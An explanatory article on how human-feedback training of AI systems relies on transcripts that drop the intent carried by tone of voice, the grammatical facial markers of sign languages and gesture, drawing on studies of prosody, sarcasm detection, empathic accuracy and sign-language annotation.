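# Human feedback and the intent that transcripts leave out: prosody, facial grammar and gesture

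## What does a transcript leave out, and where does human feedback rely on one?

The sentence "You're leaving already" can be a statement, a question or a reproach. A level or falling pitch makes it a statement, and a rise at the end makes it a question. A speaker who stretches the last word and lets their voice sink can make it a reproach, meaning that the guest ought to have stayed. The written words are the same in all three cases. A careful transcriber can add a question mark to show the question, but written English has no mark for the reproach.

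Developers train AI systems on human judgments, mostly about written words. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate an AI system's responses and training shifts the system towards the ones they prefer. RLHF is appealing because most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method from experiments with Atari games in 2017 to ChatGPT, which OpenAI said at launch was trained with RLHF.

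### Terms for voice, face and hands

A *transcript* here means the written words of an utterance, without a record of how the person said or signed them. *Prosody* is the pitch, timing, loudness and voice quality of speech, such as the rise in pitch that makes "You're leaving already" a question. A *paralinguistic cue* is a feature of the voice that conveys emotion, attitude or something about the speaker without being part of the grammar, such as a tremor that shows the speaker is nervous. The two terms overlap because the same stretch of pitch can both serve a grammatical function and convey a mood.

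Sign languages use *non-manual markers*, which are movements of the face, head or body that have a grammatical or lexical function. In American Sign Language, for example, "late" and "not yet" share the same hand movement, but for "not yet" the signer also touches the lower lip with the tongue and turns the head from side to side. A *gloss* is a written label for a sign, usually a capitalised word that records the hands but not the face. The gloss YOU LEAVE can therefore mean either "you are leaving" or "are you leaving?", because it omits the raised eyebrows and forward head tilt that mark the question.

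Hearing people also convey meaning with their hands. A *co-speech gesture* is a hand or body movement made with speech that adds to or specifies its meaning. If someone says "the fish was this big" while holding their palms apart, the transcript omits the size they showed.

### From a preference to a reward

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The developers then gather *preference data*, which are records of which responses people prefer or how they rate them. Usually, a person enters a prompt, the model produces two responses, and an annotator reads both and picks one. The chosen response may still be incorrect, since the annotator only has to prefer it to the other. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. Anthropic's early work on its model Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, though Lambert notes that the researchers still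 reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training on it. Other interfaces ask for a score from 1 to 5, or only for a thumbs up or down.

Next comes the *reward model*, a model trained on preference data to score responses. It is normally a language model with one extra output: it takes in the prompt and a response and produces a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability that people will prefer response A to response B:

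P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it, and a score on its own has no meaning.

Before training, the reward model's scores are useless. To fit them, the training program uses the formula to calculate the probability of the annotator's actual choice in each recorded comparison. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is about 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger by a factor of e (roughly 2.7). Over many thousands of comparisons, the program adjusts the model to make the average penalty as small as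 it can.

The finished reward model then stands in for the annotators. The language model writes responses to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Left alone, this process tends to overshoot and find text that scores well for reasons no annotator had in mind. Developers therefore subtract a charge for straying:

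maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the language model in training, and π_ref is a copy of it from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. AI judges now supply a good deal of the feedback that people once gave. According to Lambert, academic studies find these synthetic preferences about as useful as human ones, but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Neither DPO nor AI feedback changes the input in the ordinary text pipeline, where the prompt x is a string of characters. If one user says "You're leaving already"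 as a question and another says it as a reproach, both requests are the same x, and any given reply must receive the same score for both.

### Three places where the loss can occur

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) describes research on preferences as centred on text, which is not a serious limitation for typed conversations. But when people speak or sign to an AI system, tone and expression can be lost from the user's request, the AI's spoken reply, or the person's own evaluation of that reply. It helps to treat these losses separately, because fixing one does not fix the other two.

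The clearest case is a dictated request. When a user dictates to Claude, according to Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation*, software converts the speech to text and prompts the model with the words "as if you had typed them out". Anthropic then deletes the recording. It does not train on the voice, but it may train on the transcribed text if the user has allowed it to use their chats. OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* describes a similar process for ChatGPT, except that the user can edit the text before sending it, and so can put some of the tone into words or punctuation. People who dictate also know that they are composing text, so they probably rely less on their voices to convey meaning than they would in conversation.

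Live voice conversation is a harder case, because the user may well expect the system to hear how they sound. The newsletter writer jjtechish, in *HOW TO*, a guide to ChatGPT's voice feature, reports that OpenAI may train on transcripts of these conversations, depending on the user's plan and settings, but uses the audio only if the user chooses to share it. OpenAI states that its separate feature for recording meetings uses the audio only for transcription and deletes it afterwards. There is a decent privacy argument for these limits, since a voice can identify its owner. Mistral AI, by contrast, tells users of its free, Pro and student plans in *Do you use my voice messages to train your models* that it may train on their recordings unless they opt out. These are product policies, and they don't specify what the companies play or show to paid annotators. Still, where only the transcript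 survives, anyone judging a reply cannot recover the tone of the request, however careful they are.

An AI's spoken reply may also be judged from its words alone, sometimes before the audio exists. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used recorded telephone conversations to train a system that listens and talks. At each turn the system drafted ten replies as text, and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each draft from 0 to 10 for coherence, relevance and fit with the dialogue. A kind delivery and a curt one of the same draft would therefore get the same score. To account for this, the researchers built separate preference sets for the sound, with about 32,000 pairs for audio quality, 61,000 for intelligibility and 22,000 for emotion, compared with 51,000 for the words. Both replies in each sound pair used the same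 words.

That separation misses how well the voice suits the words, though listeners respond to both together. The emotion score comes closest to measuring this, by comparing the emotion in the synthetic voice with that of the person who spoke at the same point in the original call. But the system's words may differ from that person's, and a warm tone that suited one reply may not suit another. Arora and colleagues mention a working voice system whose developers left the sound out of the evaluation altogether, transcribing real conversations and having a language model judge the text.

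Even when annotators listen to replies, those replies were often first written as text. According to Broukhim and colleagues, most preference research on speech uses datasets collected in writing and read aloud by a synthetic voice. The intonation in these recordings does not convey the intent behind a reply, because the synthesiser added it after the reply was written.

The last place where human feedback relies on a transcript is the evaluation. If a user sighs at a spoken answer but clicks thumbs up because it was right in the end, the feedback includes only the click. When someone clicks a thumb, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, but this records what the two parties said, not how the user took it. A sigh or frown like this is *implicit feedback*, a reaction that the person did not give as a rating but that may show what they think of a response.

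It also matters who rates the replies. In PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, participants rated the replies in their own conversations on a slider from 1 to 100, without seeing the number. Lambert, prompted by the AI researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the author of a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, because people may reward a model for agreeing with them. But when a request is spoken, the speaker remembers whether it was a question or a reproach, while an outside annotator has to guess from the transcript. The speaker's rating can therefore reflect a tone that is missing from the stored prompt. This helps the judgment, but the reward model still has to predict it from the text alone.

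### What people mean and what escapes them

Only some of what a transcript drops is intent. In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) distinguished two senses of "to mean". In the first sense, spots mean measles only if the patient actually has measles. In the second, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted. Grice called the second sense nonnatural meaning. On his account, a person means something by an act in this sense if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention".

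Two of Grice's examples show why the last clause is needed. In the first, someone shows a husband a photograph of another man being too familiar with his wife. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had found it by accident, so showing it does not mean anything in the nonnatural sense. A drawing of the same scene is different because he learns something from it only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle.

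A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, as spots are of measles. A deliberate frown may lead the onlooker to the same conclusion, but Grice argued that it loses some or all of its power to convince if the onlooker doesn't recognize what it is for. The reproachful "You're leaving already", a signer's raised eyebrows in a question and palms held apart to show the size of a fish all work like the deliberate frown. A nervous tremor in the voice is a natural sign, like the spontaneous frown.

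Grice also described an intermediate case, in which a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help. The child wants her to notice and may not mind her knowing this, but Grice declined to call it meaning because she can tell that the child is unwell from the pallor alone. A user who doesn't try to hide their tiredness from a voice assistant is in much the same position.

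In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, first published in 1956, the sociologist Erving Goffman made a related distinction between the expressions people give and those they give off. People give expressions through words or substitutes for words, used openly to inform, and give off whatever others treat as a symptom. This differs slightly from Grice's distinction. For Grice, a reproachful tone is meant if the speaker relies on the listener to recognise the reproach, but the listener may still take it as a symptom, in which case Goffman would count it as given off. Goffman also warned that his distinction is only a first approximation, because people fake symptoms. In the Shetland community he studied, visitors put on a sociable face just before they reached a cottage door, and some who suspected that the household was watching did so from a long way off.

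Intent in the strict sense covers only what someone means the other person to recognise. A transcript loses some of this, along with much that nobody meant to convey. These unintended signals can still be evidence of what a person wants. Goffman describes a Shetland crofter's wife who served local dishes to a guest from the mainland. She smiled at his compliments and watched how fast he ate to check whether he meant them. A developer who could hear a user's sigh could check a thumbs-up in the same way. But observers read too much into such signals. Goffman observed that audiences find embarrassing meanings in gestures that were accidental or that the performer never intended to mean anything. A user who sighs after an accurate answer about a cancelled flight may have no complaint about the answer.

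## How much of a speaker's meaning is in the voice alone?

Much of what a voice conveys is already in the words. "Are you leaving already?" usually ends on a rise, but the word order makes it a question even in a monotone, so a transcript without punctuation loses very little. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, class "You're leaving already?" as an echo question, in which prosody is the only cue without punctuation. An unpunctuated transcript therefore loses the question entirely. Measuring such losses requires separating what the voice adds to the words from what it repeats.

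### What English speakers do with their voices

In English, pitch typically rises towards the last word of a yes-no question, rises and falls on a word the speaker wants to emphasise, and falls at the end of a phrase (Regev, Ohams and colleagues, 2025, *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*). Speakers also emphasise a word by saying it louder or stretching it, and they tend to lengthen the last word of a phrase and pause before the next.

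In American English, questions with "what" or "why" typically end on a fall, so a final rise isn't simply a spoken question mark. Statements with a final rise also have a narrower use than ordinary questions. The linguist Christine Gunlogson observed that people don't use them neutrally. Someone who says "You're leaving?" has usually seen a coat or a suitcase, while someone who asks "Are you leaving?" may have no idea either way.

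Stress can change which question a person is asking. A speaker who stresses "Clara" in "Why did Clara fire Tom?" wants to know why she was the one who did it, and a good answer might be that Tom's own manager was on leave. A speaker who stresses "fire" wants to know why Clara didn't do something milder, and the answer might be that Tom had already had two written warnings. A speaker who stresses "Tom" is asking why he lost his job when his colleague kept hers. Each answer may be true, but it is nearly useless to someone who asked one of the other questions. An annotator who has only the transcript and must choose between two of these answers has to guess.

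Timing can also change how words group together. In "She called the customer from Leeds", a pause after "customer" suggests that she called from Leeds, while without the pause the sentence more likely means that the customer is from Leeds.

Words alone are sometimes enough to convey irony. Yadavalli and colleagues give the example "Wow, the dog smells amazing after rolling around in the garbage!", which hardly anyone would take as sincere. But a reader with no context can't tell whether "I really love this place!" is praise or a complaint. English has no single sarcastic intonation. Some speakers flatten the sentence and others exaggerate the enthusiasm, and the mismatch between the delivery and the words often reveals the sarcasm.

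Listeners can also hear doubt. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), the psychologists Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams had people answer general-knowledge questions aloud and rate how strongly they felt that they knew the answers. Other people then listened to the recordings and judged whether the speakers knew. Listeners had less confidence in answers that came late or ended on a rising pitch, and the speakers had felt less sure of those answers. But a long pause before "I don't know" made listeners think it more likely that the speaker did know the answer but couldn't bring it to mind. In Grice's terms, the delay is a natural sign and the rising pitch may be a deliberate hedge, and a transcript of the words alone omits both.

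### Measuring the voice in bits

These examples show that the voice can matter, but not how much it matters on average. Yadavalli and colleagues measured this with *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is a feature of an utterance, such as whether it is sarcastic, and X is a channel, such as the transcript or the recording. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone reads or hears the utterance, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone reads or hears it through X. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

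The starting uncertainty comes from counting labels. If a share p(y) of the utterances has the label y, then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and a collection that is half sarcastic and half sincere has an H(Y) of exactly 1 bit.

Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, so the researchers estimated it by training a classifier to give a probability for each label from the transcript. They then averaged minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, using utterances outside its training data. Developers fit reward models with the same kind of penalty, but here the logarithms are base 2, so the answer is in bits. A classifier that always answers "50% sarcastic" has an average penalty of 1 bit, so the estimate of the mutual information is zero. One that always gives the correct label a probability of 80% has a penalty of 0.32 bits, so the estimate is 0.68 bits.

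The researchers then did the same with classifiers that take in the recording. A recording contains the words as well as the voice, so the contribution of the voice is the difference between the two results:

MI(Y; A | T) = MI(Y; A) − MI(Y; T)

where A is the audio and T is the text. Strictly, this difference covers everything in the recording that is not in the transcript, including laughter, room noise and clues to who is speaking. Yadavalli and colleagues would have preferred to isolate the prosody, but no suitable model takes prosody alone as its input. They argue that the rest of the sound contains little that bears on sarcasm, emotion or questions.

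For sarcasm, the researchers used 690 utterances from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. For emotion, they used a large collection of podcast speech in which each utterance has one of ten labels. For questions, they used about 19,000 more utterances from the same podcasts, about half of them questions. An utterance counted as a question if its transcript ended in a question mark, and the researchers removed the punctuation before training. The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The audio classifiers used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and wav2vec 2.0, a model pretrained on sound alone.

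| Feature | Uncertainty at the start | Removed by the text | Removed by the audio | Added by the voice | Audio compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 bit | about 0.02 | about 0.22 | 0.20 | over 10 times |
| Emotion | about 2.4 bits | at most 0.05 | about 0.5 | 0.46 | over 10 times |
| Question or not | about 1 bit | about 0.27 | about 0.65 | 0.38 | 2.4 times |

Yadavalli and colleagues report the last two columns and the share of the starting uncertainty that the audio removed, which was 0.22 for sarcasm and 0.20 for emotion. Most of the other figures follow from these by arithmetic.

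The last two columns rank the features differently. The voice matters least for questions by the ratio, but in bits it adds nearly twice as much information about questions as about sarcasm. The ratio for questions is low because the words already provide a good deal of the information, through inverted word order and words like "why". The ratio for sarcasm is high because the words gave GPT-2 almost no information, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large result. Emotion ranks highest in bits partly because it has ten labels and so more uncertainty to remove. The information the voice adds is about 38% of the starting uncertainty for questions, but only about 20% for sarcasm and emotion. The bits and shares are more useful than the ratios for judging how much intent a transcript loses.

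Ten times as much information also doesn't make a guess ten times as accurate. Suppose someone judges whether lines are sarcastic, half of them are, and the judge is equally good with both kinds. An accuracy of 58% corresponds to about 0.02 bits of information, and 77% to about 0.22. Close to chance, information grows roughly with the square of the lead over guessing, so a lead of 27 points gives more than ten times as much information as a lead of 8. That is a real advantage, but the more accurate judge still gets almost one line in four wrong. Even with the recording, roughly four fifths of the uncertainty about sarcasm and emotion remained.

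### How far the figures can be trusted

Apart from sampling error, a classifier's average penalty can only overstate the true remaining uncertainty, because a better classifier might always exist. The text and the audio may therefore both contain more information than estimated, and the estimated difference between them could be too high or too low. GPT-2 is a weak text model by current standards. To recognise the sarcasm about the dog, a model needs information about what garbage does to a dog, and fine-tuning on a few hundred lines of comedy won't provide much of it. If a better model found 0.06 bits in the words instead of 0.02 and nothing else changed, the ratio for sarcasm would fall from about eleven to under four, while the voice would still add 0.16 bits. Yadavalli and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2 did little better than smaller ones, but even the largest has only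 1.5 billion parameters. They acknowledge that stronger models might give better estimates for both speech and text.

The sarcasm figures also rest on only 690 utterances, so a value as small as 0.02 bits could be partly luck. The researchers trained each model many times with different settings and kept the run with the lowest loss on the test data, which makes any classifier look slightly better than it is. The utterances come from television comedy, where actors perform sarcasm so that an audience will notice it, and any laughter on the soundtrack could help an audio classifier. Having equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic utterances also inflates the figures. If only one utterance in twenty were sarcastic, the starting uncertainty would be about 0.29 bits, and no channel could remove more than that.

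Every test used a single sentence without the conversation around it. Earlier work on the same comedy dataset found that the previous lines help detect sarcasm, and Yadavalli and colleagues expect a longer stretch of text to provide much more information than the sentence alone. A language model in a chat normally receives the whole conversation, so the loss there is probably smaller than the loss shown in the table. For example, "I really love this place!" is far less ambiguous after three complaints about the service. The figures are a better guide to an opening request or a short voice command, where there is little earlier text.

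Removing punctuation matters more for questions. Speech recognisers commonly add question marks, and a correctly placed one in "You're leaving already?" recovers much of what the voice added. No standard mark does the same for sarcasm or irritation, though italics and emoji can help when a person is typing. On the other hand, the researchers discarded utterances shorter than two seconds, which presumably excluded many of the short echo questions that depend most on pitch.

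The emotion labels came from people who listened to the recordings. The 0.46 bits therefore measure what a voice conveys to others, which may differ from what the speaker felt, and they don't distinguish feelings the speaker meant to show from those shown unintentionally. All the speech was in English. In a language such as Mandarin, where pitch also distinguishes words, the voice may convey emotion differently.

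### A voice can be predictable and still matter

Other research finds that the words predict much of the prosody, which can seem to contradict these results. In *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) measured the pitch, loudness, length and following pause of each word in 585 hours of English audiobooks read by 2,456 speakers, and trained language models to predict these features from the text. Every feature was partly predictable. For example, the word itself gave about 0.21 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) about how far it stands out from the three words before it, and the full sentence gave 0.48. Loudness was the hardest feature to predict from the words.

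This method can't show what percentage of prosody is redundant, because pitch and duration vary continuously, and the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of measurement and can even be negative. For pauses, Wolf and colleagues start from an entropy of about −5.2 nats, and a percentage of a negative number would be meaningless here. Yadavalli and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting labels, which have an ordinary entropy that cannot fall below zero.

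Regev and colleagues used the same audiobooks to test how much surrounding text the predictions need. They gave the models between zero and nine words on each side and removed the punctuation, which Wolf and colleagues had left in. For most features, the predictions stopped improving after three to eight earlier words and one or two later ones. Earlier words did little or nothing to improve predictions of length and pauses. Regev and colleagues suggest that prosody helps listeners whose memory of the earlier words is fading, because it repeats locally what they would otherwise have to work out from words further back. They also point out that audiobooks may exaggerate the overlap between text and prosody, because authors write books to make sense without a voice.

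This is consistent with the result for sarcasm, because the amount of prosody that the words fail to predict is a poor measure of how much intent a transcript loses. A model could predict nearly every pause and emphasis in "I really love this place!" and miss only the slight flatness that turns it into a complaint. Almost all of the prosody would then be redundant, but the remainder would reverse the meaning. A cold, by contrast, can change a speaker's voice in ways that no text could predict, but those changes are unrelated to what the speaker means.

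By contrast, the voice seems to add very little information about grammar. Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, applied the method of Yadavalli and colleagues to the way words group into phrases, using 44,000 sentences from audiobooks and 298,000 from unscripted conversations between strangers. Uncertainty about the full structure of a conversational sentence started at 37.2 nats. Knowing only how long each word lasted reduced it to 33.7, and knowing only the words reduced it to 5.25. Adding the timing to the words did not help, as the estimate with both was slightly worse, at 5.30. Timing alone had its largest proportional effect on the boundaries between phrases in conversation, where it removed 10.2% of the uncertainty.

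Extra information can't increase uncertainty, so this result reflects a limit of the models. Min and colleagues had a good pretrained model for the text but only a small new one for the timing, and they warn that they may have underestimated what timing adds. They also left out pitch. Still, they plausibly explain the result by saying that sentences like "She called the customer from Leeds", in which only the voice settles the grouping, are rare. They compare prosody to an error-correcting code, which repeats information in case some of the words are lost. This suggests that a transcript keeps most of a sentence's grammar and loses more of the speaker's attitude, at least in English. A small average loss can still include a serious loss in the few sentences where the grouping depends on the voice.

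### Readers, listeners and viewers

Because the classifiers stand in for people, their results should be compared with those of human readers and listeners. One of the closest experiments is in Kruger, Epley and colleagues' *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005). One student sent another a set of serious and sarcastic statements, either by e-mail or as a voice recording, and the recipient judged which were sarcastic. Recipients were right about 73% of the time when they heard the statements and about 56% when they read them, where guessing would give 50%. If the errors fell evenly on both kinds of statement, these rates correspond to about 0.16 and 0.01 bits, compared with about 0.22 and 0.02 for the classifiers of Yadavalli and colleagues. The results are surprisingly close for such different material. They suggest that GPT-2's limitations don't fully explain the poor result for text, since human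 readers of single statements also did barely better than chance.

The senders expected their partners to be right about 78% of the time in either medium. Further experiments in the series traced this overconfidence to egocentrism. People "hear" their intended tone as they write and find it hard to imagine reading the message without it. Users who dictate a request to an AI system may likewise overestimate how much of their tone the words convey.

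Words do much better when the task is to work out what someone is thinking. In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) filmed pairs of students arguing over which films had been the most influential of the past ten years. One student from each pair then watched the recording, stopped it wherever they remembered having had a thought or feeling, and wrote it down, such as "Why am I doing this?" or "bored". The researchers cut 16 excerpts, about 28 seconds long on average, each ending at one of these moments, and showed them to 197 other students as full video, sound only, a transcript or silent video. Two coders compared each guess with what the filmed student had written and scored it from 0 to 2, for a maximum total of 32.

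Students asked to infer both thoughts and feelings scored 9.06 with full video, 8.86 with sound only, 6.12 with the transcript and 4.15 with silent video. Hearing the voice clearly improved on reading the transcript, but adding the picture to the sound made almost no difference. When the researchers shuffled a sample of answers so that they no longer matched the excerpts, the average score was 1.89, a fair baseline for guessing. Students with the transcript scored about 60% as far above that baseline as those with sound only.

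In one comparison by Hall and Schmid Mast, hearing the voice raised students' scores for inferring thoughts from 2.74 to 4.90, but their scores for inferring feelings only from 3.38 to 3.96. This doesn't fit neatly with the common expectation that words reveal thoughts and the voice reveals feelings. In the researchers' informal survey of 19 adults, 11 associated words more with thoughts and only one associated them more with feelings. The scores don't establish that tone reveals thoughts best, because only 13 students were in the sound-only group and the pattern changed with the instructions. Among students whose task was to infer feelings only, the voice helped more with feelings than with thoughts.

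An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. According to Hall and Schmid Mast, Archer and Akert (1977) showed people short scenes of spontaneous behaviour and asked factual questions, such as which of two women is the mother of a baby. Archer and Akert gave another group only typed transcripts, and concluded from that group's results that the words did not contribute to accuracy at all.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is the choice of material. The question about whose baby it was would have been pointless if the women in the scene had said, so a test like this needs scenes whose words don't give the answer away. Hall and Schmid Mast's excerpts, by contrast, were ordinary arguments, in which people often say roughly what they think. Hall and Schmid Mast suggest that people look to the words first and rely on the voice and face when the words are uninformative or plainly contradict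 the delivery. Their method may favour the words slightly, because the filmed students heard their own words again before writing down what they had been thinking. Half a minute of dialogue also gives a reader far more to work with than the single sentences in the sarcasm tests, which probably explains most of the gap between a transcript that gets 60% of the way and one that is barely better than guessing.

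The widely repeated claim that 93% of communication is nonverbal comes from experiments by the psychologist Albert Mehrabian, which are at the far end of this range. In one, from 1967, listeners heard single words such as "thanks", "maybe" and "terrible" in a positive, neutral or negative tone, and judged the speaker's attitude towards the person addressed. In another from the same year, participants heard only the word "maybe", in different tones, while looking at photographs of faces. Mehrabian combined the results into a formula for how much a person seems to like someone: 7% from the words, 38% from the voice and 55% from the face, which makes 93% for voice and face together. A 2006 textbook, quoted in a guest post by Gonen Dori-Hacohen on the blog of the journal *Research on Language and Social Interaction*, credits Mehrabian with the suggestion that "as much as 93% of conversational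 meaning is communicated nonverbally", but his experiments did not measure conversational meaning.

These percentages are weights for predicting a rating of liking when the signals disagree. They depend on how strongly the experimenters varied each signal, and the word "maybe" conveys almost no liking or disliking by itself. Mehrabian himself warned against applying the formula to anything other than feelings and attitudes. Even for judging emotion, later researchers doubted that any one channel matters most in general. Noller (1985) quotes Ekman and colleagues, who thought it "unwise to claim that one channel predominates in judging people", and cites Krauss and colleagues, who saw little reason to assume that people judge emotion mainly from nonverbal signals.

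In more recent experiments, reported in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017), more than 1,800 people in the United States took part in or observed conversations, with sound, picture or both, and judged the emotions of others. On average, people who only listened judged more accurately than people who could also see. But when Kraus compared the whole pattern of each person's emotion ratings with the ratings of the person being judged, he found no significant difference between listening alone and listening with the picture in three of the five experiments. A reanalysis of all five, *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), concluded that the advantage was too slight to matter in practice. That still fits Hall and Schmid Mast's finding that the picture added almost nothing to the sound.

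Most of Kraus's comparisons keep the voice, so they can't show what a transcript loses. *Best Way to Recognize Emotion in Others*, from Neuroscience News, describes one condition that comes closer, in which some participants heard a computerised voice read the transcript of a conversation. This kept the words but removed the speakers' intonation, and these listeners were the least accurate of all. The result supports the view that human prosody helps people recognise emotion, but the artificial voice may account for part of the drop, since a flat machine reading can sound bored or cold in a way that a printed page does not.

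## What does a signed sentence lose when only the hands are recorded?

In an English transcript, word order and words such as "do" or "why" identify many questions. Signers' hands often give fewer clues. Oomen, Esselink and Roelofsen (2026), in *Polar questions in Dutch Sign Language (NGT)*, report that the linguist Ulrike Zeshan compared 37 sign languages and found that signers most often mark an ordinary yes/no question with the face, head and body, without adding a sign or changing the order. About a quarter of the languages had a question sign, but signers could leave it out. A record of only the hands can therefore fail to show that a sentence is a question.

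### Grammar on the face

The raised eyebrows that make YOU LEAVE a question in American Sign Language (ASL) are one of many such markers. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026) draws on a long line of research into them, including Charlotte Baker-Shenk's 1983 dissertation on how signers mark questions. Signers lower their brows for *wh-questions*, which English forms with words like "where" and "why". They raise their brows for conditionals, usually with the sign IF, a pattern that Scott Liddell analysed in 1980 and Ronnie Wilbur and Cynthia Patschke in 1999. For negation they shake their heads, usually with a sign such as NOT.

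Sometimes only the face or head shows that a sentence is a question, a negation or a conditional. *A Case Study of a Deaf Autistic Adolescent’s Affective and Linguistic Expressions* gives the example MIDDLE NAME YOU, which means "What is your middle name?" if the signer keeps their brows lowered, although no sign corresponds to "what". SMALL MEDIUM LARGE with the same brows asks which of the three someone wants. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many sign languages a headshake can negate a sentence that has no negative sign. Of the 205 ASL conditionals that Karabüklü and colleagues collected, 50 had no cue on the hands.

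Other movements change the meaning of a single sign, as the tongue and head do when they turn "late" into "not yet". *Including Facial Expressions in Contextual Embeddings for Sign Language Generation* (Viegas, Inan and colleagues, 2022) shows two frames from German weather forecasts in which the interpreter signs RAIN. In one, the interpreter also lowers the brows and wrinkles the nose, which changes the meaning to heavy rain. ASL has one main sign for "large", and signers use the face, the mouth and the size of the movement to make it mean anything from big to enormous.

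How long a marker lasts also matters, because it applies to the signs it accompanies. In the sequence RAIN GAME CANCEL, raising the brows over RAIN alone can make it a condition, "If it rains, the game is off", while raising them from start to finish can make the whole sentence a question. *Processing Real-Life Recordings of Facial Expressions of Polish Sign Language* explains that signers of that language keep their brows up throughout a yes/no question, but in a wh-question they may lower them either for the whole sentence or only for a question phrase at the end. Linguists disagree about whether such markers belong to syntax or are closer to intonation, though a record of the hands omits them either way. Wendy Sandler has argued for intonation, and Roland Pfau and Josep Quer's overview gives non-manual markers both grammatical and prosodic roles.

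The rules are looser than a textbook list suggests. *Discriminant Features and Temporal Structure of Nonmanuals in American Sign Language* (Benitez-Quiroz, Gökgöz and colleagues, 2014) reports that in an ASL sample, the brows moved down in 89.4% of wh-questions, but also in 23.2% of other constructions. Dutch Sign Language is even less regular. In an older study of 77 yes/no questions, mostly from a guessing game, signers put their heads forward in 78% and raised their brows in only 57%. When Oomen and colleagues used role play to vary the answer signers expected and the evidence they had just seen, lowered brows were rather common, and the most consistent marker was forward movement of the head or body. In British Sign Language, however, a corpus study found forward head movement in only 15% of yes/no questions.

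Oomen and colleagues suggest that in Dutch signed questions, raised brows can show that the signer hopes for a yes, wants confirmation, is surprised or is opening a new topic, while lowered brows can show doubt. When signers asked whether someone called Kim was a vegetarian, which they had no reason to care about, only one of 11 questions had raised brows. When they would have wanted a yes, for example about a train at nine or free entry, 51.4% of 70 questions did. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and 11 questions is a small number. If they are right, a record of only the hands can lose both the fact that someone is asking and the answer they hope for.

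### From video to gloss to English

For *Eyebrow position in grammatical and emotional expressions in Kazakh-Russian Sign Language* (2020), Kimmelman, Imashev and colleagues filmed nine native signers producing short sentences as statements and as questions. One sentence has two signs, GIRL and FALL, in the same order in both versions. In the video of the question, the signer also raises their eyebrows. An annotator who writes down only the signs produces the gloss GIRL FALL. A translator who has only this gloss must choose between "The girl fell" and "Did the girl fall?", because English has no neutral form, and will most likely choose the statement.

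The question is lost when the video is glossed, and the loss is hard to notice in the translation because "The girl fell" is a complete English sentence. Suppose the signer was asking an AI system about a report from their daughter's school. An annotator who reads the translation would find a reply thoughtful if it expressed concern and asked whether she is hurt. A reply that looked up what happened would seem cold to the annotator, even though the signer wanted that reply. The loss would be much smaller in WHERE GIRL FALL, because the gloss would still include the sign WHERE.

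Linguists have ways around this problem. Kimmelman and colleagues put a question mark after the gloss. In a common notation in ASL research, a line above the signs shows how long the marker lasts, with a label such as "y/n" at the end. Some collections record much more detail. The one Karabüklü and colleagues used has 2,048 ASL utterances with separate, timed records of head movements, mouth movements and eye gaze, along with their grammatical functions.

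Few collections are as detailed, because the work is slow. *How2Sign* (Duarte, Palaskar and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 79 hours of ASL video, in which linguists needed about an hour to gloss 90 seconds. At that rate, glossing the whole collection would take roughly 3,200 hours, and the glosses would still leave out the grammatical uses of the face. After years of effort, only 28% of a 140-hour corpus of Flemish Sign Language has been fully annotated, according to *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Alishzade and Abdullayeva, 2026). The largest collections, with thousands of hours of signing from the web and television, mostly have captions but no glosses.

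Viegas and colleagues tried to measure what glosses lose by counting parts of speech in the German weather forecasts. The spoken text contained 5,628 adjectives and the glosses 648, about 12% as many. For nouns the figure was 81% and for verbs 84%. The interpreters expressed some of the missing adjectives, like "heavy", with their faces. They may have left out others, since they were working live, and software that labels parts of speech in German sentences may misread strings of glosses. So the count probably overstates how much meaning the face carried.

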